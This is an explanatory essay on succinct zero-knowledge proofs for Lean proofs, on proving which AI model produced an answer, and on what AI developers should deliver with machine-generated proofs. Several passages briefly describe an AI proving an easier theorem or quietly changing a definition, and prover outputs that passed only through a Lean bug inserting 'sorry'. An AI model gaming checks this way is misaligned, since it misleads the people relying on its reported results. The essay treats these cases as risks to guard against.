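Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh published zkPi, the first SNARK for Lean proofs, in 2024. They designed a circuit by hand, a fixed network of simple arithmetic operations, to represent Lean's rules. The SNARK is zero-knowledge, so it shows that somebody has a proof accepted by this circuit without revealing the proof.

*microLean and macroLean* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a student project at MIT, describes a circuit that covers only part of Lean. The circuit leaves out quotient types, which the axiom `Quot.sound` is about, and a rule that identifies a function *f* with the function that sends *x* to *f*(*x*). It cannot check a proof that needs either feature.

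Wang and colleagues tried two ways to avoid designing circuits by hand. In one, microLean, they wrote a new checker for a simplified version of Lean in about 100 lines of Lean. They then translated the checker into Lurk, a language that can produce a SNARK for the run of any program written in it. The simplified logic is strong enough to state Fermat's Last Theorem, but it lacks features that real Lean proofs use all the time, so they couldn't translate existing proofs automatically and had to write new ones by hand.

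MacroLean uses the existing kernel nanoda instead and aims to cover all of Lean. It works in four steps:

1. A standard tool exports the Lean proof and everything it depends on.
2. Nanoda checks the export inside SP1, a simulated processor that keeps a record of its run.
3. SP1 produces a proof, several megabytes long, that nanoda ran correctly.
4. If the user wants a short, zero-knowledge proof, a second system proves that SP1's own verifier accepted the long one.

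The final proof comes with fingerprints of the checker, the exported file and the theorem's statement. A verifier who knows what these fingerprints should be can tell if a prover has used an altered checker or passed off a proof of one theorem as a proof of another.

Wang and colleagues compared the systems on three elementary theorems. The table shows their results for the hardest, which states that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* for all natural numbers.

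| Method | Time to produce the proof | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lean | – | 61 KB | 2.6 ms |
| microLean | 67 s | 3.5 MB | 576 ms |
| macroLean, long proof | 120 s | 5.6 MB | 135 ms |
| macroLean, short zero-knowledge proof | 957 s | 4 KB | 276 ms |

For all three theorems, macroLean's short proof was about 4 KB and took less than 0.3 seconds to verify. Each short proof took 15 to 19 minutes to produce. Most of that time went to the final step, which always uses a circuit of the same size, so its running time doesn't grow with the theorem. The step before it took 12 seconds for the easiest theorem and 120 for the hardest, and Wang and colleagues expect it to become the main delay for larger proofs. They found no other obstacle to using macroLean on larger theorems, but they don't report results for any larger theorems.

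MicroLean reached its limit much sooner. Wang and colleagues wrote a microLean proof that √2 is irrational, but they couldn't generate a SNARK for it, even with a second checker designed to be faster. Lurk also crashed repeatedly on more complicated proofs.

None of these proofs saved the verifier time, since running Lean directly was at least 48 times faster on every theorem. Theorems this small are a poor test of whether the encoding is worth the extra computation, because Lean has so little to check.

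### Bugs in the encoded checker

A SNARK for a Lean proof shows that a particular program ran and accepted the proof. If that program has a bug that lets it accept a false theorem, a SNARK for that theorem can still be valid. If the SNARK is also zero-knowledge, nobody else can inspect the Lean proof to see how it exploits the bug.

Wang and colleagues recount a similar case from 2026. Google had announced a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common type of encryption and, to avoid publishing the algorithm, gave a zero-knowledge proof that it had one. The security company Trail of Bits found bugs in the code behind that proof and used them to produce a valid SNARK for an even more efficient algorithm that it didn't have.

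MacroLean is probably less exposed to this danger than microLean because nanoda is an established kernel. But Wang and colleagues had to modify nanoda, for example by moving the code that reads the exported file out of the protected run. They say none of the changes affect its ability to check proofs. For microLean, they formally verified part of the checker in Lean, but not the Lurk translation that produces the SNARKs.

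The cryptography can have bugs too. Lean's *ArkLib* describes a library in which researchers formalize the security proofs of SNARK protocols, because a bug that lets someone prove a false claim can be "catastrophic". This work could rule out errors in a protocol's design, but someone would still have to verify the protocol's code, which is mostly in Rust, and the checker whose run the protocol certifies.

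## What does sampling add when a computer can check the whole proof?

For most Lean proofs, sampling adds nothing useful, because a kernel can read every step and has no unread steps where an error could hide. When Computational Complexity discussed the Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, the first commenter wrote that "Lean made the PCP theorem obsolete", at least for proofs, and wanted another application to teach students. (There is one. Computer scientists mostly use the theorem to show that some problems are hard to solve even approximately.)

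The Riemann Hypothesis proof supports the commenter. HeadTopics reports that con-leche checked all of it in about 3 minutes and nanoda in about 28. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that nanoda used 80 threads, or parallel streams of work. If all 80 threads were busy throughout, one thread would need about 37 hours, which is still practical.

Proofs could also become much longer before full checking stopped being practical. If checking time grows in proportion to length, a proof 1,000 times as long would take con-leche about two days and nanoda about 19 days. This is an extrapolation, and a proof with heavy calculations could take far longer.

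Encoding a proof adds a lot of work to the full check, because the prover has to run the checker on the whole proof to get the record that it then encodes. For the hardest theorem that Wang and colleagues tried, Lean checked the proof in 2.6 milliseconds, while macroLean needed 120 seconds, about 46,000 times as long, to produce even its long encoded version. If that ratio held for other theorems, encoding would save computing time overall only when more than about 46,000 people used the encoded proof instead of running Lean themselves.

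### The two methods side by side

The Riemann proof's export takes up about 61.6 GB (61,570,595,788 bytes), according to Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann*. Nobody has published a SNARK for the proof, so the table combines its full check with macroLean's results for elementary theorems.

| | Kernel reads the whole proof | Short encoded proof |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's time | 3 to 28 minutes for the Riemann proof | Under 0.3 seconds |
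| Data the verifier reads | 61.6 GB | About 4 KB, plus the statement |
| Prover's extra time | None | 15 to 19 minutes for elementary theorems |
| Chance that a false proof passes by luck | None | Can be made negligible, such as 1 in 10³⁰ |
| What people have to trust | Lean's rules, the checker and the hardware | All of these, plus the cryptography and the encoding software |

Since macroLean's last step always uses the same circuit, the short proof shouldn't grow much with the theorem. The verifier would therefore read about 15 million times less data if macroLean could encode the Riemann proof.

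The prover's time is the obstacle. MacroLean took about two seconds for each kilobyte of the hardest theorem's proof. At that rate, the Riemann export would take about four years on a similar computer. Multiplying nanoda's 37 hours of work by 46,000 gives nearly 200 years instead. Both figures extrapolate by a huge factor from a measurement on a tiny theorem, so neither is a forecast. But the work can be split, and 1,000 machines would reduce these times to between a day and a half and ten weeks.

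Encoding starts to save the verifier time at a fairly small file size. In the tests described earlier, Lean's official kernel needed 0.38 seconds for a 3.6 MB file, which is longer than macroLean's short proof takes to verify. This crossover is approximate because the measurements come from different computers. But hardly anyone would use 15 minutes of a prover's time to save a verifier a tenth of a second.

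### Proofs that have to stay secret

Secrecy is the best reason to encode a Lean proof today, because anyone who isn't allowed to see the proof can't fully check it, however fast the kernel is. Wang and colleagues consider secrecy their system's main advantage.

They suggest two uses. A software company could show that its program meets a specification without publishing the proof, which might reveal how the program works. A security researcher could show that an attack on a product exists without telling anyone how to carry it out. A proof about a real program would probably take much longer to produce than macroLean's proofs of elementary theorems.

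Mathematicians might also want this for a result whose author isn't ready to publish. If OpenAI had its unreleased Yang–Mills proof in Lean, a SNARK could have convinced outsiders that the proof existed while the committee kept it private.

MacroLean reveals a little about the proof. Its output includes the number of definitions, theorems and axioms in the checked file, which gives a rough indication of the proof's length. Someone who guessed the file's exact contents could also use its fingerprint to confirm the guess.

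The alternative is to let a trusted auditor see the proof under a confidentiality agreement. This takes far fewer resources, and the auditor can look for signs that the proof exploits a bug. It works only if both sides can agree on an auditor.

### Many verifiers, or very small ones

A small device can run a Lean kernel if the proof is small. The checker kiota needed about 11 MB of memory and less than a millisecond for many of the simplest tests in the Lean Kernel Arena. For large proofs, memory is often a bigger problem than time. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, which covers all of Mathlib, the fastest checker finished in 63 seconds but needed 5 GB. A version of another checker, kefir, for WebAssembly (a format that web browsers can run) took 7.6 minutes and used 2.7 GB.

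A good phone could perhaps check all of Mathlib. The Riemann export is about ten times as large, and if memory use grew in proportion, the WebAssembly checker would need about 28 GB. A bank card or a sensor has far less memory than that. Even a capable checker may fail on a particular proof. Kiota accepted Mathlib after 37 minutes but stopped before finishing OpenAI's fluid proofs, after 7 minutes.

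A weak device can also rely on somebody else's full check. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes how a computer with no network connection rebuilt the Riemann export and got the same file, byte for byte. Everyone who checks that file can therefore refer to it by the same fingerprint. If the organisations behind Lean signed a statement that the file with this fingerprint had passed, a phone could verify the signature almost instantly.

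Relying on other people's checks works well for a famous theorem that dozens of people check in a weekend. It works less well if an AI sends a single customer a proof about a software update, because nobody else may have checked it. The customer would have to run a full check, trust the AI's developer, or ask for a succinct proof.

Blockchains are the clearest case of many verifiers. Thousands of computers that don't trust each other have to agree on every transaction's result, and without succinct proofs each repeats the same calculations. In May 2025 Succinct, the company behind SP1, reported proving more than 93% of the blocks in an Ethereum test in under 12 seconds each, using a large cluster of graphics processors. This is the company's own figure for a different kind of computation, but it suggests that macroLean's times on three small theorems are far from the best the technology can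 do.

### Proofs too large to send

Some of the largest formal proofs come from SAT solvers, when they show that no choice of true and false values satisfies a formula. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to prove that if every whole number up to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, three numbers of the same colour must satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². The proof took up almost 200 terabytes. A year later, Heule's proof for Schur number five, a similar problem with five colours, took up two petabytes, about 32,000 times as much as the Riemann export.

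The times below assume a connection that carries a gigabit per second without interruption.

| Proof | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann Hypothesis | 61.6 GB | 8 minutes |
| Three squares in one colour | 200 TB | 19 days |
| Schur number five | 2 PB | 6 months |

For the two-petabyte proof, 4 KB would be an enormous reduction, but encoding time also grows with the proof. At macroLean's two seconds per kilobyte, encoding would take about 125,000 years on one computer. A system designed for SAT proofs should be far faster, because each step is much simpler than a step in Lean, but it would still have to process two petabytes.

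Heule, Kullmann and Marek published a compressed certificate of 68 GB, from which anyone with enough computing power can reconstruct their 200-terabyte proof and check it. The recipient does more computation but receives about 3,000 times less data, and the method requires no cryptography.

A formally verified program has checked the whole two-petabyte proof, so the proof's size didn't prevent a full check, but only limited who could do one. A succinct proof would be useful to people who don't trust that check and can't repeat it.

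### Evidence that a particular model gave the answer

Some claims are about which computation somebody ran. Suppose a company sells access to a large language model but secretly answers some requests with a cheaper one. The customer can't rerun the model to check, because the company doesn't share the model's weights (the numbers set during training).

The company could publish a fingerprint of the weights and send with every answer a succinct proof that the model with this fingerprint, given this prompt, produces this answer. These proofs need exact arithmetic, but neural networks usually calculate with approximate decimals, so the company would first have to convert the model to whole numbers. The proof would then cover the converted model, whose answers may differ slightly from the original's.

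In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published such a system, zkLLM. It produced a proof of less than 200 KB for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. An ordinary run of a model that size takes about a second, so producing the proof takes hundreds of times as long as producing the answer. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need about 19 hours per proof. Newer systems are probably faster, but this is still a long time to spend on an everyday question.

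An auditor with access to the weights could rerun a random sample of answers with much less computation than succinct proofs require. If the company used the cheaper model for 5% of requests, rerunning 100 random requests would reveal the substitution more than 99% of the time. The same spot check would almost certainly miss one altered answer among a million, so if a single answer matters that much, it could be worth waiting 15 minutes or even 19 hours for a succinct proof.

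Knowing which model gave an answer doesn't show that the answer is right. If the answer is a theorem with a Lean proof, the customer can check the proof with Lean's kernel and doesn't need to know which model wrote it. Proofs of inference are therefore most useful when an output has no certificate of its own, or when a rule requires a specific approved model to make the decision.

### Interactive proofs for claims with no short proof

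For some claims, nobody knows a proof short enough to check in full or to encode. One such claim is that the first player can force a win from a given position in Hex, a game in which players take turns filling cells to try to connect opposite sides of the board. As in generalized chess, a written proof may have to include a response to every possible move by the opponent. The verifier could play against the AI, but losing would show only that the verifier had played badly.

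In an interactive proof, the verifier asks random questions that a dishonest prover is unlikely to answer consistently. Building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that such proofs exist for any claim a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if doing so would take an unreasonable amount of time. Claims about which player can force a win in Hex qualify because every move fills a cell, so a game can't have more moves than the board has cells.

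In a simple example game, the first player picks *x*, then the second player sees it and picks *y*. Each number must be 0 or 1. The first player wins if the numbers match, so the second player can always win. Suppose an AI claims that the first player can force a win.

The verifier turns the rules into a formula, *g*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − *x* − *y* + 2*xy*, which is 1 if the numbers match and 0 if they don't. A choice of *x* wins against both replies if *h*(*x*) = *g*(*x*, 0) × *g*(*x*, 1) equals 1. In fact *h*(*x*) = *x* − *x*², which is 0 for both choices, so the AI has to lie about it:

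1. The AI says that *h*(*x*) = *x*, which would make 1 a winning choice.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 999, say 7, as the value of *x*. The AI's formula gives *h*(7) = 7, but the true value is −42.
3. To defend its answer, the AI has to give a formula for *g*(7, *y*) whose values at 0 and 1 multiply to 7. It offers 6*y* + 1. The true formula is 13*y* − 6.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 5, as the value of *y*. The AI's formula gives 31. The verifier works out *g*(7, 5) from the rules, gets 59, and rejects the claim.

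The formulas have values at 7 and 5, even though neither is a legal move, and two different formulas of low degree agree at only a few values. The verifier accepts only formulas of degree at most 2 in the first step and at most 1 in the third, so a false formula can match the true one at no more than two values of *x* and one value of *y*. Cheating therefore succeeds at most 3 times in 1,000.

A longer game needs more rounds, including some that stop the degrees from doubling with every reply. The number of rounds still grows only with the length of the game, not with the number of ways to play it, and the verifier never looks at a complete list of moves.

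The prover has a much harder job. To know that *h*(7) is −42, it has to combine the results of every possible line of play, so knowing the best move isn't enough. In the chess example from earlier, ten turns with 30 replies each gave 590 trillion lines, and ten more turns would make the calculation hopeless. An AI that finds strong moves by intuition therefore couldn't prove that they win. Interactive proofs help a weak verifier check a prover that has done a huge calculation, rather than one that relies on good judgement.

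Generalized chess is harder than Hex if its rules don't limit the length of a game. As far as anyone knows, a single prover can't convince a verifier this way for that version of chess, but László Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that two provers who can't communicate could.

The prover's work can be much lighter for more ordinary calculations. In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum described an interactive proof in which the prover does only moderately more work than the calculation itself takes, if the calculation has a suitable structure. Many of today's succinct proofs, including zkLLM's, use the same kind of exchange.

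Interactive proofs of this kind need no cryptographic assumptions, so they hold against a prover with unlimited computing power. But the record of the exchange won't convince anyone else, since the prover and verifier could have agreed on the questions beforehand, so each new verifier has to question the prover again. Choosing the questions with a hash function, as Micali did, turns the exchange into a file that anyone can check, but this requires the usual assumptions about hash functions.

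### What sampling leaves unchanged

A succinct proof has the same specification gap as the Lean proof behind it. The verifier also relies on the same rules of logic and the same checker, but can no longer check the original proof with a second kernel.

The cryptography adds its own assumptions. Many SNARKs, including the one macroLean uses for its short proofs, require a trusted party to generate shared data in advance. Bailey and Miller (2024), in *Formalizing Soundness Proofs of Linear PCP SNARKs*, explain that this party starts from secret random numbers known as "toxic waste". A prover who learned them could prove false statements. These SNARKs also assume that certain elliptic curve problems are hard to solve, but a large quantum computer could solve them. MacroLean's long proof avoids both risks because it uses hash functions instead, so a verifier who can accept several megabytes doesn't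 need the trusted party.

Bailey and Miller cite two earlier papers that found flaws in a widely used SNARK library, and warn that such a flaw could undermine a whole system without any outward sign. They wrote a program that checks a SNARK's soundness in Lean and used it to verify six designs. They say this puts the soundness of the six "beyond doubt", but that holds only under their assumption about what a cheating prover can compute. Their proofs cover the designs, not the code that implements them. The system macroLean uses for its short proofs isn't one of the six.

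Other projects are verifying the code that turns a program's run into equations. A Lean project listed on Reservoir has proofs about the parts of SP1 that handle single instructions, such as addition, division and loading from memory. Nethermind's *Towards formal verification of the first RISC-V zkVM* (2025) announced similar work on a rival system, RISC Zero, starting with selected components. If these projects succeed, people will have to trust less new code. Somebody will have to run a kernel on each of their proofs in full, because using SP1 to check a proof that SP1 is sound would be circular.

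### Choosing a method

The choice to use sampling depends on whether a proof exists and who can read it. In every case, a person must first confirm that the formal statement is the right one.

1. If the verifier can get the whole proof and has a computer that can check it, run a kernel on all of it. For an important result, run a second, independent kernel too.
2. If the proof is public but the verifier's device is too weak, use a signed verdict from someone who has run the full check, provided the verifier trusts them.
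3. If the proof is secret, too large to send, or meant for many verifiers who trust nobody in common, ask for a succinct proof, as long as the prover can afford to produce it. Keep the original so that someone can check it in full later.
4. If the claim is about which program or model somebody ran, rerun a random sample when occasional cheating would be tolerable. Ask for a succinct proof when a single false answer would do serious harm.
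5. If nobody knows a short proof but the prover can carry out the entire calculation, use an interactive proof.
6. If none of these is possible, treat the claim as unproved.

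## What should a requirement ask the AI to hand over?

In 2026 mathematicians began to write down what AI companies should deliver along with a proof. Most of these documents are advice, and the binding rules apply only to people seeking something in return, such as a registry entry or a prize.

### Who asks for formal proofs now

The most detailed advice comes from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine researchers hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to AGMAI's website, OpenAI had approached some of them about joining an external advisory board, and they set up an independent group instead. They take no payment and have no power over any company's decisions.

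AGMAI surveyed mathematicians, received more than 600 replies, and published its recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* on September 29th, 2026. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI recommends the usual preprint, peer review and talks. It asks for a formal proof only when nobody understands the paper yet. In that case, the company should formalize the proof "as far as possible", or state clearly how much it has formalized if finishing would take unacceptably long. The formal proof partly replaces the author who would normally vouch for the argument.

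The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), and more than 4,400 people have signed it. The declaration advises authors to provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate" and suggests that professional organisations insist on formal verification "when appropriate", but it doesn't define either phrase. In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard and recommended that formal proof "supplement" existing practice. According to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), neither formal nor AI-based checking relieves authors of responsibility for their claims.

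Palomar, a public registry of Lean-verified mathematics, has stricter rules. Kim Morrison launched it in August, according to Lean FRO, the non-profit behind Lean. Terence Tao explains in his announcement, *Palomar*, on his blog What's new, that people who aren't Lean experts find it hard to tell whether a repository proves what its description claims. To get an entry, authors must supply a proof of every statement they advertise, and Comparator checks it using two independent kernels. Palomar warns that passing this check doesn't establish that a result is significant, new, peer-reviewed or faithful to its source.

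The LeanFrontier collection accepts machine-generated proofs based only on their mechanically checked properties and doesn't ask for a human explanation. The Lean Pool collection takes only completed formalizations and maintains them afterwards.

The Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) has strict conditions for its million-dollar prizes, but a formal proof isn't among them. A qualifying outlet must have published the solution, at least two years must have passed since then, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. The outlet normally needs a peer-review process. If the institute then thinks the solution deserves detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the field, according to Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026). The Riemann proof came out as Lean code without a paper,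 so the two years can't start until a qualifying outlet publishes it. (OpenAI has said that it won't claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.)

Many journals and publishers have guidelines on disclosing the use of AI and proof assistants, according to the Leiden Declaration. A referee can learn from a disclosure how the author produced an argument, but still has to judge whether the argument is correct.

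Software buyers can already ask for formal verification through the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Its highest assurance level, EAL7, requires a formally verified design. It does not require a proof about the finished code, which may differ from the design.

### A complete submission

Suppose a customer wants an AI to prove the theorem about primes of the form 4*k* + 3. The customer first writes a file with the formal statement. The AI should return a proof of this statement, along with the other items in the table.

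| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A statement file that the recipient controls | The AI proves an easier theorem or changes a definition |
| The complete proof | The AI claims a result that it can't prove |
| Exact software versions | The proof stops compiling, or an imported definition changes |
| A list of axioms | The proof assumes something the recipient wouldn't accept |
| A readable account | People can't learn from the proof or reuse its method |
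| A map between the account and the formal proof | Readers trust a lemma that Lean never checked |
| A list of what isn't proved | Readers assume that the proof covers more than it does |

Controlling the statement file is easy for this customer, but harder when an AI company announces a new theorem that nobody else has formalized. Palomar lets submitters write the file themselves and tries to keep it readable by limiting it to 1,000 lines, requiring explanations of its definitions, and allowing it to import only Lean's core and three named libraries. The proof can use other libraries because the kernel checks it.

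For famous open problems, outsiders can prepare the statement in advance. But in the discussion that Rute started, Joseph Myers pointed out that Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures relied on more than 4,000 lines of Lean code that weren't yet in Mathlib. Anyone using those statements would have to check the relevant definitions or trust the people who wrote them.

The recipient should also choose the software version, because an old one may contain a known bug. In 2025, Lean users found that some published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were invalid because they relied on a bug in a July 2024 version of Lean. When a command that searches for a useful lemma failed, Lean sometimes inserted `sorry` without a warning. A newer version had fixed the bug, and listing the axioms would have exposed the problem even in the old version.

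A list of axioms is most useful if the recipient has said beforehand which ones are acceptable. Harmonic's proofs for the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad relied on compiled calculations, so Morrison had to review those parts by hand, and she concluded that they were fine. Rute doesn't rule out an extra axiom for an earlier result that is too hard to formalize, but he thinks each one makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

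AGMAI wants the readable account to be a paper in the usual mathematical style, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. It also wants the company to search the literature and credit earlier work, even if its model found the same ideas independently. The group suggests including data that links the written text to the Lean code.

Palomar already requires a simple version of this map. Each entry must label its relationship to its sources as, for example, "formalizes", "adapts" or "independently-proves". A Lean proof that proves a paper's theorem by a different argument should be labeled "independently-proves", which would have been a useful warning for readers of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. But a label for a whole paper can't show which lemmas differ.

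The list of what isn't proved matters most when the AI gets stuck. If the AI offers a theorem that assumes a missing lemma, the customer has to approve the new statement, and the list has to include the lemma. For a program, the list might include its running time and any code the translator couldn't handle.

### What the labs have handed over

OpenAI's contact with the future members of AGMAI followed an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The letter raised concerns about companies using open problems to benchmark AI, according to WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026). In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) calls OpenAI's response to the letter the original impetus for the group. OpenAI's announcement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, says that its model's progress surprised even the company's own mathematicians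 and led to internal discussions about how to prepare the field.

OpenAI followed some of the group's advice when it released its 722 manuscripts in October. It disclosed how many problems it had tried and that each result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. It also promised to keep earlier versions available and pay for workshops about the results, as Exame (2026) reports.

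The release fell short in other respects. AGMAI had asked for a summary of the model's reasoning for every result, but OpenAI provided only ten summaries. The group had also asked for a repository that no AI company controls, but OpenAI used a GitHub repository that it manages. AGMAI's most basic request was that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. OpenAI replied only that it was working to make the model available.

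At a Royal Society meeting on October 29th, many mathematicians still complained about secrecy and almost impenetrable papers, and felt that the labs weren't keeping their promises to be more transparent, according to Hindustan Times. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced three more results but released the AI's output for only two, withholding the Yang–Mills proof.

OpenAI announced the result before the committee was convinced, so outsiders heard a claim they couldn't test. It's reasonable for a company to check a proof before releasing it, but a requirement that covered the announcement as well as the paper could make the company wait to claim the theorem until it was ready to hand over the proof.

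### Three rules, three kinds of work

A requirement also has to settle when the AI must provide a formal proof. The table compares three possible rules.

| Rule | Research theorem | Cryptographic library | Business plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Must wait until someone formalizes it | Must wait until every required property has a proof | Can never fully comply |
| Where feasible | Can appear without a formal proof if its status is clear | Needs proofs only where the developer can't call them infeasible | Needs proofs for calculations and fixed limits |
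| Above a stated level of risk | Usually exempt | Needs proofs | Exempt if little is at stake; otherwise can't fully comply |

Always requiring machine-checkable output is the easiest rule to enforce, but it would have held back more than half of OpenAI's main results in October. For the library, the rule is only as good as the list of properties to be checked, which could leave out timing, for example.

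A business plan shows why the rule can't cover everything. Suppose an AI recommends that a bakery open a second shop, which would cost £12,000 a month to run and earn £2 on each loaf before those costs. The AI can prove that selling 200 loaves a day for 30 days covers the costs, but nobody can prove that customers will buy that many. Under a strict rule, the bakery would have to reject every plan or accept the break-even calculation as proof of the whole recommendation.

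"Where feasible" suits the bakery and the theorem better. The AI proves the calculation and marks the sales forecast as an assumption for the owner to judge. But somebody has to decide what is feasible, and a developer has an obvious reason to call expensive work infeasible. Runtime Verification's engineers had to rewrite parts of a Linux driver before their tools could translate it. Another company could have stopped there and claimed a proof was impossible. The recipient can guard against this by naming the required properties, a budget and a deadline before the work starts.

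The risk-based rule concentrates effort where errors do the most damage, and it clearly covers a cryptographic library. In Rute's discussion, Timothy Chow gives the example of a government trying to convince others that its strange new cryptographic design is provably secure. Such an opponent has almost unlimited resources and expertise, so the recipient would need to choose the security definitions as well as check the proof.

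Theorems are harder to classify by risk because a harmless one can become important later. One of OpenAI's October results is a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast algorithms can be, with implications for areas such as database management. The rule should therefore apply when someone wants to rely on a theorem for something important, even if the theorem was exempt when it was published.

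The best option combines the last two rules. An AI would normally provide proofs where feasible and label everything else as unproved. Above a stated level of risk, people would refuse to use a program that lacks the proofs they named in advance. For claims that nobody can prove, such as a sales forecast, they would require other evidence, and more of it as the stakes rise.

### Objections to requiring proofs

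A strict rule could lose useful informal results. Labelling them as unproved avoids most of this loss, because experts can still read them and others can formalize them later. The label has to be prominent, because even OpenAI said that some of its unformalized manuscripts might have problems.

Developers may also choose specifications that are easy to meet. If the recipient writes the specification, a developer can't replace "sorts the list" with the weaker "returns a list in order", but this doesn't help when a company picks its own research problems. Alper and colleagues worry that companies will favour questions that suit automated mathematics over questions that experts consider more important. A rule about proofs could make this worse, since a problem with a short formal statement is easier to submit. The best available remedy is AGMAI's request that companies explain how they chose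 their problems and how many comparable ones their models failed to solve.

For many mathematicians, the most serious objection is that a correct proof may bring no understanding. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) describes expanding human understanding as the primary goal of mathematics. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) goes further and calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work, whose real product is understanding. On this view, an AI that hands over a perfect Lean file has still delivered only the less valuable part of the work.

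This is a good reason to require a readable account as well, but the formal proof is still just as useful for establishing that a result is true. A readable account written by an AI may not be enough either. AGMAI proposes that AI companies pay for the human work of understanding their results, while independent non-profits decide which efforts to support. Harvard CMSA's report recommends giving mathematicians credit for turning verified AI proofs into readable mathematics.

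Finally, small groups may not be able to afford formalization. A requirement that costs a large company very little could keep a lone mathematician from publishing. AGMAI avoids much of this problem by addressing its request to AI companies and leaving the usual norms in place for papers that a human author understands. Small software teams with risky code have no such exemption, because an error does the same damage whoever wrote it. Public funding could help them. Alper and colleagues call for public computing infrastructure, including for machine learning. A shared library, verified once, would also spare each team from proving its own.
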